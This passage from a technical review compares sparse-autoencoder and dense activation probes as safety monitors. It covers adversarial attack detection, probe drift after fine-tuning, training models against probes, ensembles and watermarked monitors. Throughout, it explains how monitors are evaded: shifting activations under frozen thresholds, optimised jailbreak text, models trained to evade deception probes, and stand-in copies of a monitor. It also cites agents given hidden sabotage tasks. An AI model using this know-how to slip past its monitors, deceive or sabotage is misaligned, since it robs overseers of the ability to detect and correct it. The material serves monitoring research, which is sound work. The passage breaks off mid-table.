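
Latents did better in a somewhat different test. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) concerns models that take both images and text, which people can mislead by changing an image slightly. The paper's detector, SAEgis, selects the 256 latents, out of 32,768, that respond more to altered images than to clean ones. It flags an image as altered if the number of these latents that are active exceeds a threshold set on clean images. The dense baseline compares the activation vector with the average vectors of clean and altered images.

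When the test images came from the same source as the training images, the two single-layer detectors did about equally well, with average F1 scores of 93.7 for SAEgis and 93.0 for the dense baseline. On images from another source, such as medical scans instead of everyday photographs, the scores fell to 88.4 and 75.1. The baseline's score fell further because of false alarms. It caught 92.5% of the altered images, compared with 85.3% for SAEgis, but only 67.8% of its flags were correct, compared with 93.3% for SAEgis. The comparison would have been clearer if the thresholds had given both detectors the same false-positive rate on the new images.

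When images were altered by a new method, the share of altered images caught fell by an average of 43.3 percentage points for the baseline detector and 46.6 for SAEgis. Combining several layers removed nearly all of this loss for both. SAEgis needed at least 128 latents to detect altered images consistently, which suggests that a detector using only ten would have done worse.

The people who made these alterations were trying to mislead the model, not the detectors, so this was not an adaptive test. Detecting an alteration is also a different task from detecting harm. Altered inputs may leave traces in many latents even when a probe for harmful content misses them, but an evader who knew about the detector would try to avoid leaving those traces too.

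### Putting the autoencoder inside the model

Another result seems to contradict the idea that sparse representations are fragile. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted an SAE into the residual stream of six language models, so the remaining layers received the SAE's approximation ĥ instead of h. They then took about 218 harmful prompts per model, added text optimised to make the model comply, and counted how often it gave a harmful answer.

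With text optimised against the original models, the insertion reduced the average success rate from 59.4% to 17.5%. Sparser SAEs had a stronger effect. In Gemma 2 9B, where such text succeeded 77.3% of the time without an SAE, it succeeded as follows with one:

| Active latents per token | Success of transferred text |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

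The trend was the same but much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where success rose from 0.5% to 2.3% as the number of active latents increased from 32 to 256. With about 218 prompts, that is roughly one success at 32 latents and five at 256.

These experiments tested the model's behaviour, not a monitor. A monitor's SAE runs beside the model, which keeps computing with h, but the SAE in this study changed what the model did next. The study used no probe or threshold, and "success" meant a harmful answer rather than a missed flag. The table gives the sparsity of the SAE, not of a probe.

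The SAE may protect the model by discarding some of the small differences in h that the added text depended on. The same loss can harm a monitor. Smith and colleagues found that dense probes did worse on ĥ than on h. A very sparse SAE may also make the model worse at handling text in general, which would lower the added text's success rate without making the model safer in a useful sense. Even with no added text, inserting an SAE raised the share of harmful prompts to which Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers from 18.8% to 26.1%.

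The experiments also show how much a transferred test can overstate protection. Saiyed and colleagues optimised further texts against the models with the SAE in place:

| Model | Original model | With SAE, transferred text | With SAE, adaptive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
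| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

The adaptive text did better than the transferred text on four of the six models but worse on the two Llama models. An evader who knows about the SAE can always use the transferred text instead, so the optimisation must have failed to find the most effective text for the Llama models, and 14.2% and 5.5% understate what an adaptive evader could achieve. Even so, the models with an SAE were harder to mislead than the originals in this experiment.

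Saiyed and colleagues also found that the added texts activated similar latents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.36 between different added texts and 0.09 between added and random text. They take this as a sign that such texts share a small set of features, which might help a detector. But the random texts overlapped with one another almost as much (0.33), so the similarity isn't special to text written to mislead a model.

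An inserted SAE could in principle help a monitor. If the later layers receive only ĥ, they can't use information that the SAE discards to produce the harmful behaviour, and a probe on the latents reads what those layers use. Saiyed and colleagues did not add a probe to the modified models, which would be needed to test this.

### A matched comparison

No published experiment appears to show whether sparse or dense probes are easier to evade when both start out equally accurate and inputs are adapted separately to each. In the closest experiment, from *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, both kinds of monitor ended up detecting almost no altered inputs.

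A better experiment would begin with one language model, one layer and one set of labelled texts, and train four linear probes:

- a sparse probe on sixteen SAE latents
- a probe with weight on all the latents
- a dense probe on the SAE's output ĥ
- a dense probe on the original activations h

All four should read the same tokens with the same pooling rule. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of having few weights, since both read the same dictionary. Comparing the last two would show how much the SAE reduces robustness by discarding information.

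Each probe's threshold should give the same false-positive rate, say 1%, on harmless texts similar to the harmful ones. Thresholds set on other texts can be badly off. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a dense probe to block 1% of general instructions. With this probe in place, 26% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones went unanswered, compared with 8% without it. The probes should also detect the same share of unaltered harmful texts. Researchers can arrange this, for example, by training each probe on several amounts of data and comparing versions that perform equally well. Probes with equal detection rates can still have different margins, so researchers should report the margins too.

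The evader would then get the same number of attempts and the same limit on edits against each probe, with full knowledge of that probe. An altered text should count as evasion only if the model still shows the monitored behaviour. The limit on edits should start very low and rise in steps, because a test in which every probe fails completely can't rank them. Each probe's result would be a curve of its detection rate against the number of edits. The model's weights would stay fixed, unlike in experiments that train a model against its probes.

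Researchers should also run every probe on the texts altered to evade the others. Suppose a sparse and a dense probe both detect 90% of the unaltered texts. After five edits aimed at the sparse probe, the sparse probe detects 40% and the dense probe 80%. After five edits aimed at the dense probe, the sparse probe detects 75% and the dense probe 45%. The fair comparison is between each probe's detection rate on the edits aimed at it, and the difference between 40% and 45% is small. A researcher who tested only the edits aimed at the sparse probe would have concluded that the dense probe was twice as good.

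The experiment also needs a control in which the evader makes edits without targeting any probe, to show how much editing alone reduces detection. It needs several independent runs as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a test three times on a model with no safeguards and recorded which harmful requests succeeded in each run. Agreement between the three pairs of runs was 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The third run overturned a conclusion that had seemed clear from the first two.

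If the sixteen-latent probe failed after fewer edits than the probe on all the latents, the likely cause would be its small number of weights. If both failed early and the dense probe on h did not, the SAE would be a more likely cause than the number of weights. If all four failed after about the same number of edits, their features probably depend on the same few properties of the text, and adding more weights would offer little protection.

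## Fine-tuning, and training a model against its own monitor

Developers update their models often, and the resulting drift can make an old probe fail. Training that uses the probe's own score is a much harder test. Dense probes that stay fixed during such training fail quickly, while probes that the developer keeps refitting have held up well so far. Nobody appears to have tested a probe that reads only a few SAE latents under the same training, so the evidence on sparse probes is indirect.

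### Which dense probes go stale

The frozen probes tested by Duan, which often lost accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning and rarely after quantisation, covered four tasks. Some were far more fragile than others:

| What the probe detects | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
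| Requests the model should refuse | 7.9% | 0% |

Each row covers 630 comparisons, with fine-tuning and quantisation combined. The privacy probes also started weakest, with a median AUROC of 0.85, so a smaller drop was enough to make them unusable.

Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they depend on fine detail, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number. Fine-tuning may displace such detail more easily than a broad property like harmfulness. If so, a sparse probe on a few narrow latents could have the same weakness. Two of the seven fine-tuning set-ups also trained the model to handle personal information differently, so they probably changed the activations that the privacy probes read. But training on refusals barely affected the refusal probes, so training a model on a behaviour doesn't always degrade the monitor for it.

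Refitting a probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases Duan checked. To see how refitting can help, suppose harmful and harmless texts differ by 2 along the first coordinate of the activation vector, and the probe reads only that coordinate. An update then rotates the difference to 1.2 along the first coordinate and 1.6 along the second. Its total length is still 2, but the old probe detects only the 1.2 along the first coordinate. A refitted probe puts weight on both coordinates and detects the full difference.

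An operator can often repair a probe without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. In one test this repaired all 111 stale probes, though to count as a success a repair had only to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70. Shire and Kim cite another study that followed frozen probes through successive stages of post-training, in which a similar repair closed much of the gap but sometimes did worse than leaving the old probe alone.

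Refitting a probe can also fail to fully restore its performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes while a model learned a coding task by reinforcement learning. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The model had either lost some of the information or stored it in a form the refitted probe couldn't read.

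### When the threshold stays put

AUROC can hide drift altogether, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful texts follow the same curve centred on 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless texts and 75% of harmful ones. If an update raises every score by 1, the monitor flags 9% of harmless texts and 95% of harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the monitor flags almost no harmless texts but only 37% of harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases.

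Shire and Kim found failures in both directions among public models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of their 18 main comparisons, including the one in which it rose from about 1% to 15%. The problem was worst for harmless prompts that sounded harmful. At one layer of the same model, the share of these that the probe flagged rose from 5% to 48%. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-positive rate instead fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973, so it would not have revealed the drop in detection.

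Lost detection is the more dangerous failure because nobody notices when a monitor misses a harmful request, whereas users complain when it blocks harmless ones.

The false-positive rate depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. Shire and Kim trained one model for 100 steps on general instructions, and the rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target. After 100 steps on safety data, it was 10.5 times its target. Most of the failures came from changes in the mean and spread of the scores of harmless prompts. An estimate that used only the new mean and spread came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 comparisons.

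Operators can correct the false-positive rate with little effort by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. In nine comparisons, this brought the rate back to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the comparison with the largest rise in false positives, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones preserved the ranking but often left the false-positive rate well off target, so operators who use this method should also reset the threshold.

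### Do single latents survive an update?

A probe on SAE latents and the SAE itself are both trained on the model as it was before fine-tuning. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity of the raw activations stayed at 0.96 or above, but the latents, read with an SAE for the original model, changed much more. At layer 22, their similarity fell to 0.557 after training on a logic task and to about 0.71 after training on arithmetic or on refusals.

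This gap doesn't prove that sparse probes lose accuracy sooner. If activation vectors have a large component in common, their cosine stays high even when the rest changes. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but a dense probe that relied on the last two coordinates would fail completely. Chopra also compared all the latents, while a sparse probe reads only a few. It would be more useful to test how well frozen sparse and dense probes detect the same thing before and after fine-tuning, but no published study appears to have done this.

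*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly changed a small group of latents. Setting the most changed latents to zero rapidly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, while zeroing random latents did little harm. The paper also cites earlier evidence that a latent usually keeps a similar meaning after fine-tuning. A sparse probe for threats might therefore still work after training on mathematics but not after training on conversations about violence. Chopra found changes in unrelated latents, such as ones for computer code after training on logic, but that finding is based on only ten to fifty latents per case.

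Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how quantisation affects individual latents by rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B to fewer and fewer bits and correlating each latent's values with its original values on the same texts. A latent counted as surviving if the correlation stayed above 0.9. The share that survived was 99% at 8 bits, 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits. At 6 bits, none of the correlations fell below 0.5, so the rounding degraded many latents without destroying them.

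Frozen dense probes lost little under quantisation, even in a 4-bit format, but this result isn't directly comparable with the one for latents. The tests of latents used the simplest kind of rounding, while the tests of dense probes used standard methods, several of which reduce rounding errors. A latent with a correlation of 0.85 may also still separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Latents with high peak values were much more robust. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. Strongly active latents were also the least affected when researchers replaced words with synonyms, which is a second reason to build a sparse probe from them.

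If the old latents no longer fit, the operator can train a new SAE on the updated model, but its latents may differ substantially from the old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. The latents that a probe needs may be among the more stable ones, because later work cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the unstable ones carry little predictive information. Even so, someone would have to select the latents and check their labels again, whereas refitting a dense probe takes one logistic regression.

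### Training against the probe

Ordinary model updates change a probe's scores as a side effect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen instead used probe scores as the only training signal for making models less harmful or more honest. Their experiment shows that training can quickly defeat a frozen probe, and that the outcome depends heavily on whether the probe is updated.

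For harmfulness, they started with two models that comply with dangerous requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals. At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probes scored every token of the answers. Training then adjusted a LoRA adapter to reduce the probe loss:

loss = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ)

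Here zₖ is the score from probe k, and a positive score means "harmful". With a single probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or below adds nothing. A second term penalised changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests.

The researchers concentrated on two detectors. One was a single linear probe on the activation vector h, which makes it dense. The other was a set of 16 non-linear probes, which flagged a token if any of them fired. These probes shared a learned layer that turned h into new features, and a penalty kept most of the features inactive. The researchers also tried a single non-linear probe and a set of linear ones.

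The researchers trained the non-linear set's features for the task itself, gave them no labels, and put only a weak penalty on the probes' weights, so the set is not a sparse probe on SAE latents. It also differs from the single linear probe in the number of probes, the non-linearity and the sparsity penalty. Even a clear difference in results would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of sparsity.

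This difference did not appear with frozen probes. The probe loss fell to zero for every type of probe and both models, but the models had learned to evade the probes rather than behave better. They continued to give harmful answers, and their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40.

### Sliding across a fixed boundary

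The probe loss falls whenever scores fall, for both harmful and harmless answers, so training can reduce it by adding the same shift to every activation. If harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2, a shift that lowers every score by 4 moves the averages to −2 and −6. The frozen probe then classifies both groups as harmless, but their averages are still 4 apart.

Much the same happened in the Llama model. Over the first few steps, the activations as a whole shifted in the direction that lowered the frozen probe's score, until the probe flagged none of the harmful answers. The two groups remained separable, so someone who checked only AUROC might not have noticed the failure.

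The length of the shift needed follows the same formula as the smallest ℓ2 change to a single text. So as long as the same latents stay active, having few weights doesn't in itself make a probe easier to evade this way.

However, a sparse probe might be harder to repair afterwards. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a cut-off of 1, and its raw value is 3 on harmful answers and −1 on harmless ones. If training lowers both by 2.5, the raw values become 0.5 and −3.5, which are both below the cut-off. The latent is then zero on every text, and no threshold can separate the two groups. On a dense probe that reads the same direction, the groups would still be 4 apart, and a new threshold would restore it. The operator of the sparse probe would have to read the raw values, choose other latents or train a new SAE. This follows from how latents work, but nobody has tested how often it would happen in training.

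### What changed when the probes kept up

When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, sliding no longer worked, because the boundary moved with the activations. Each update used the same labelled answers, run through the current version of the model. The linear probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees during training. Harmfulness fell substantially with both main detectors, and the models kept most of their general knowledge and their ability to do arithmetic and follow instructions. Fitting new probes from scratch after every step worked about as well.

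Some of this improvement is less impressive because the models almost never refused outright. They redirected the request to something harmless, gave answers with no usable instructions, or produced broken text. Broken text was especially common with Mistral. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The probe loss penalises activations that look harmful but has no term for the quality of the answer.

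The improvement in honesty was more convincing. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. For example, the original model argued on request that the T. rex never existed, while the trained model objected that the premise was false.

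With only 100 prompts, the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance. Still, the set of linear probes did at least as well as the set with the sparsity penalty, so the honesty results don't show that the penalty helped.

The number of probes mattered little in the one test that isolated it. On Mistral, increasing the number of non-linear probes from 1 to 64 had almost no effect on the trade-off between safety and general ability, and a single linear probe performed comparably. On Llama, however, a set of 16 non-linear probes reached lower harmfulness than a single linear probe at the same level of general ability. These differences were smaller than the difference between frozen and updated probes.

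### Could fresh probes still detect the problem?

The researchers fitted new linear probes to the models they had trained against updated probes. The new probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes worked about as well on models trained against frozen probes, as one would expect if training had only shifted the activations.

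These results are encouraging, but they give only AUROC, and the updates of public models showed that a monitor can fail badly at its threshold while AUROC hardly changes. The main test also had the trained model read labelled answers from existing collections. A monitor has to detect harmful or dishonest answers that the trained model writes itself, and these might produce different activations. On MASK, where honesty had improved, fresh probes were weak monitors both before and after training, with an AUROC of 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones.

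Earlier studies reviewed in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* suggest that training on a detector's output can produce either better behaviour or evasion, depending on the detector's quality, the training method and how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Shire and Kim cite work on reinforcement learning in which monitors that score single tokens were highly vulnerable, while monitors that take the maximum over tokens or use attention remained robust. Under training pressure, the pooling rule may therefore matter at least as much as the number of weights.

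### Can a model suppress a feature that it needs?

One argument for sparse probes is that some features may be impossible to hide. If a model needs an internal representation of deception to deceive, training can't suppress that representation without stopping the deception. A designer could then build a sparse probe from the few latents the behaviour depends on. A dense probe puts weight on anything that correlates with the label, including features that training could change without affecting the behaviour.

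The argument requires that the features a probe reads are the ones that drive the behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a dense truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's, then ranked them again by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in each latent. The top hundred latents in the two rankings had only twelve in common, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

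To see which latents actually mattered, they removed groups of them from the activation vector:

h′ = h − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the value of latent i, and dᵢ is its direction in the SAE's decoder. The rest of the model then ran on h′ instead of h. The table gives the results for groups of 16 latents:

| Latents removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
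| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Strongest effect on the answer, by the sensitivity ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing larger groups of latents from the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%.

The third row is a concern for monitoring because removing the latents best aligned with the probe shifted its score about three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. Training could therefore lower this probe's score considerably with little change to the model's behaviour. Even when Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's entire direction from the activations, only 18.1% of answers flipped, so most of the model's answers did not require what the probe read, at least at that layer.

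The flipped answers are also weak evidence about deception. Of 90 flips in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct. Removing the latents changed which word the model chose but did not make it more honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one simple task. Later layers may also have rebuilt some of the missing information from other tokens.

The top row is more promising for sparse probes. These latents were chosen for their contributions to the score, which depend on both how strongly each latent fired and its direction. Removing them affected both the probe and the model's answers. A designer could build a sparse probe from such latents and test each one by removing it. But a removal test shows only which latents the model relies on now. After further training, the model might produce the same behaviour in another way, and nobody has trained a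 model against a probe built like this.

The experiment with frozen probes shows another gap in the argument, because the model kept giving harmful answers after their scores had fallen below the threshold. The behaviour therefore did not depend on a high score, but harmful and harmless activations still differed. If a behaviour depends on such a difference rather than on an absolute level, choosing the right features won't protect a monitor with a fixed threshold.

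### The dispute over training on internals

Refitting a probe on the finished model doesn't guarantee detection either. McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Chameleons*, found that models can be trained to evade probes that were not used in training, including deception probes the researchers fitted afterwards. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, found that some models can somewhat lower monitors' readings in simple tasks when instructed to.

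Such findings are part of a dispute about whether developers should use a model's internals in training at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued against it in a 2025 essay, *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Critics fear that a model trained against an auditing tool will learn to evade the tool without behaving any better. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2026 that research on training with internals is reasonable, and that researchers need more evidence about both its benefits and its risks to auditing tools.

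The experiments with frozen and updated probes support part of each position. The frozen probes failed in the way Mowshowitz feared. The updated probes are evidence against an absolute ban, because behaviour improved and fresh probes still worked. On Mistral, probe-guided training also balanced safety and general ability better than DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, except when DPO had as many as 5,000 pairs.

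The main disagreement is over whether this would hold under stronger optimisation. The training runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and a penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour. The researchers leave the question open. Models trained for longer might learn to evade the updated probes too, and a developer whose only evidence came from the same kind of probe might not find out. It would be safer to judge the trained model's behaviour by other means as well, and to test the monitor on examples of the model's own harmful or dishonest answers.

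Using a sparse probe as the training target could also make its labels wrong, and people value sparse probes for those labels. Training that pushes on a latent may change what the latent responds to, so a latent labelled "deception" could start responding to something else. Before relying on the label again, someone would have to check it on the trained model, using texts where the right answer is known from another source.

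## Probe ensembles and other defences, tested and deployed

Refitting a probe or resetting its threshold repairs one monitor at a time. An operator can also combine the scores of several probes, called an ensemble, into one decision. An ensemble helps when its members miss different harmful texts, but it adds little when they miss the same ones and can even do worse than a single member. The same is true of pairing a probe with a language-model classifier, as Anthropic does in its deployed monitor.

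### Averaging scores or flagging on any alarm

The simplest rule is to average the members' scores. For K linear probes, the average is

(1/K) Σ (wₖ·h + bₖ) = w̄·h + b̄

where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors and b̄ is the average of the constants. The ensemble is therefore just another linear probe, and the earlier formulas for the smallest change that flips a linear probe apply to it as they stand. Ten sparse probes that each read ten different latents, for example, average to one probe that reads a hundred. Averaging can make the weights more even, as bagging did for spam filters, but it can't detect anything that a single linear probe couldn't.

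Another rule is to flag a text when any probe's score exceeds its threshold. The unflagged texts then lie in a region bounded by several planes, one per probe. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the Safety Polytope, a method that learns such a region directly, and tried to match each plane to a readable safety concept. As *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) explains, training pushes each unsafe example beyond at least one plane and keeps safe examples inside all of them. An extra term in the training objective encourages balanced use of the planes. An operator can see which plane a text crossed, even if every plane has many weights.

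The two rules differ when the probes disagree. Suppose two probes each have a threshold of 0.5 and give a harmful text scores of 2 and 0. The average is 1, so both rules flag the text. Under averaging, an evader can leave the first score at 2 and lower the second to −1, which brings the average down to the threshold. Under the any-alarm rule, the evader has to lower the first score to 0.5, and lowering the second doesn't help.

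If all members have the same margin m, the rules can be equally hard to evade. For K probes with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, the smallest ℓ2 change in h that evades detection is √K·m under either rule. Three such probes are 1.7 times as hard to evade as one, and a hundred are ten times as hard. If all the weight vectors point the same way, adding probes makes no difference.

### What three probes gain and cost

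Suppose three probes each miss 10% of evasive texts, and the ensemble flags a text when any probe fires. If the misses are independent, the ensemble misses 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of evasive texts. If all three probes miss the same texts, the ensemble still misses 10%.

Real probes will usually share some of their misses but not all, and as probes are added, the shared misses soon make up most of what the ensemble misses. Suppose 5% of evasive texts get past every probe, and each probe also misses about another 5% independently of the others. Three probes together then miss just over 5%, and thirty would do hardly any better.

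The any-alarm rule also increases false alarms. If three probes each have a 1% false-positive rate and their false positives are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the operator has to lower each probe's rate to about 0.33% by raising its threshold, which causes it to miss more harmful texts.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful texts follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 3.61, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single probe then misses 10% of harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate and about 18.5% at a 0.33% rate.

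| Monitor | Total false-positive rate | Missed if misses are independent | Missed if misses coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Three probes at 1% each | 3% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Three probes at 0.33% each | 1% | 0.6% | 18.5% |

In the worst case, the probes raise false alarms on different texts but miss the same harmful ones. The ensemble then misses nearly twice as many harmful texts as a single probe would.

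Averaging doesn't have this drawback, because independent errors partly cancel. With the same bell curves and fully independent errors, an average of three scores would miss fewer than one harmful text in 10,000 at a 1% false-positive rate. So averaging works better against ordinary errors, but the any-alarm rule is safer if an evader can push one member's score far down.

These rates are for a single text, but an evader can try many. An evader needs ten attempts on average if each has a 10% chance of getting past the monitor, and a thousand if each has a 0.1% chance. An evader who can run a copy of the monitor may be able to make a thousand attempts with little effort. Probes that fail independently on ordinary texts may also fail together on texts optimised against the whole ensemble.

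### Making members fail on different cases

There is little evidence that a sparse probe and a dense one fail on different inputs, which is the reason to combine them. As long as the same latents stay active, a sparse probe corresponds to a single direction in activation space, which may be close to the direction of a dense probe trained on the same labels. An operator can check by computing the angle between the two directions. If the angle is 60 degrees and the margins are equal, evading both probes takes an ℓ2 change only 15% larger than evading one.

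Bricken and colleagues' latent-based and raw-activation classifiers failed together because both had learned the same accidental cue. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from sparse probes, but they picked one method per task and did not combine scores, so their result does not show whether combining them would help.

A sparse probe could have an advantage in an averaged ensemble if all its weights are positive. Its score then can't fall below the constant b, because latent values can't be negative. This limits how far an evader can lower its score to offset a high score from another probe. Nobody appears to have tested whether this matters in practice.

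Training an ensemble's probes on different data addresses shared accidental cues more directly. If the harmful examples are all commands in one training set but include many questions in another, the two probes are less likely to both treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. Different data won't help if the model has learned to conceal what it is doing. The models that McGuinness and colleagues trained could evade probes they hadn't been trained against, so adding similar probes may not catch them.

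### Combining layers to detect sabotage

Probes can also read different layers of the same model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They then used the probes to detect sabotage by AI agents in 14 simulated scenarios. In half the runs, the agent had instructions to carry out a hidden task the user hadn't asked for.

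After each step, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. They answered it "No" in one copy and "Yes" in another, and used the difference between the probe's two scores as the monitor's score.

Two of the monitors were ensembles that averaged the scores of separate probes, one for each layer. One ensemble used linear probes, and the other used small neural networks. The logistic function converted each score to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging, so the linear ensemble wasn't equivalent to a single linear probe. The conversion also limits how far one probe can offset the others, because no probe can shift the final score by more than a third.

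The other two monitors read all six layers jointly. On the larger models, all four monitors had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another, except on Kimi K3:

| Monitor on Kimi K3 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of six linear probes | 0.89 |
| Average of six small neural networks | 0.94 |
| Either joint probe | 0.98 |

The gap was wider in a second set of tasks, where the joint probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on Kimi K3 and the averaged probes scored 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the question. But on another large model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, the average of linear probes caught more sabotage steps than any other monitor across the 14 scenarios at a 1% false-positive rate.

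The joint probes also had the advantage of reading all the tokens in the last exchange, while each averaged probe read only one. The difference on Kimi K3 therefore can't be attributed to how the monitors combined layers. The tests measured accuracy on agents that had a hidden task but weren't trying to evade a probe. All four monitors read raw activations, and even the simplest had about 43,000 weights on Kimi K3.

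### Probes and text classifiers

A text classifier is a more promising partner for a probe, because it reads the text rather than the monitored model's activations. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 study, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, and that probes withstood deliberate evasion better at every level of access the evader had.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence. It compared a dense linear probe with two language-model classifiers of different sizes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model. The larger classifier's ranking of these exchanges matched the smaller classifier's more closely than it matched the probe's. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's let through fewer harmful answers than using either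 alone or combining the two classifiers.

The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. This probably matters little for the best pair, since equal weights did almost as well. The probe and classifiers were trained on similar data, so the difference in their errors probably came from what they read. However, the exchanges came from earlier attempts to get past other safeguards, so the probe and classifier might fail together more often on inputs designed to evade both.

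### A monitor with a secret key

An evader who can build a close copy of a monitor can search for its weaknesses without the operator noticing. Building a copy isn't hard with an open model and similar training data, because a newly trained probe will probably find much the same direction as the operator's. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that reads a secret direction instead.

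One defence uses a secret key to draw a random direction in activation space, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards this direction during harmful responses and away from it during harmless ones. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret direction at each token of the response and averages the results, giving later tokens more weight.

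The secret direction is in a sense the opposite of a sparse probe with readable labels, because it has weight on every coordinate and corresponds to no concept in a dictionary. Keeping a sparse probe's list of ten latents secret would probably offer less protection, because someone with similar data could rank the latents and get much the same list.

Aremu and colleagues tested the monitor on Qwen2.5-7B, with all thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. In the adaptive test, the evader knew everything except the key and optimised prompts against a stand-in monitor with a different key. For the monitors without keys, the stand-in was a similar classifier or a separately trained probe. The table shows how many harmful responses escaped detection:

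| Monitor | Prompts not aimed at a monitor | Prompts aimed at a stand-in |
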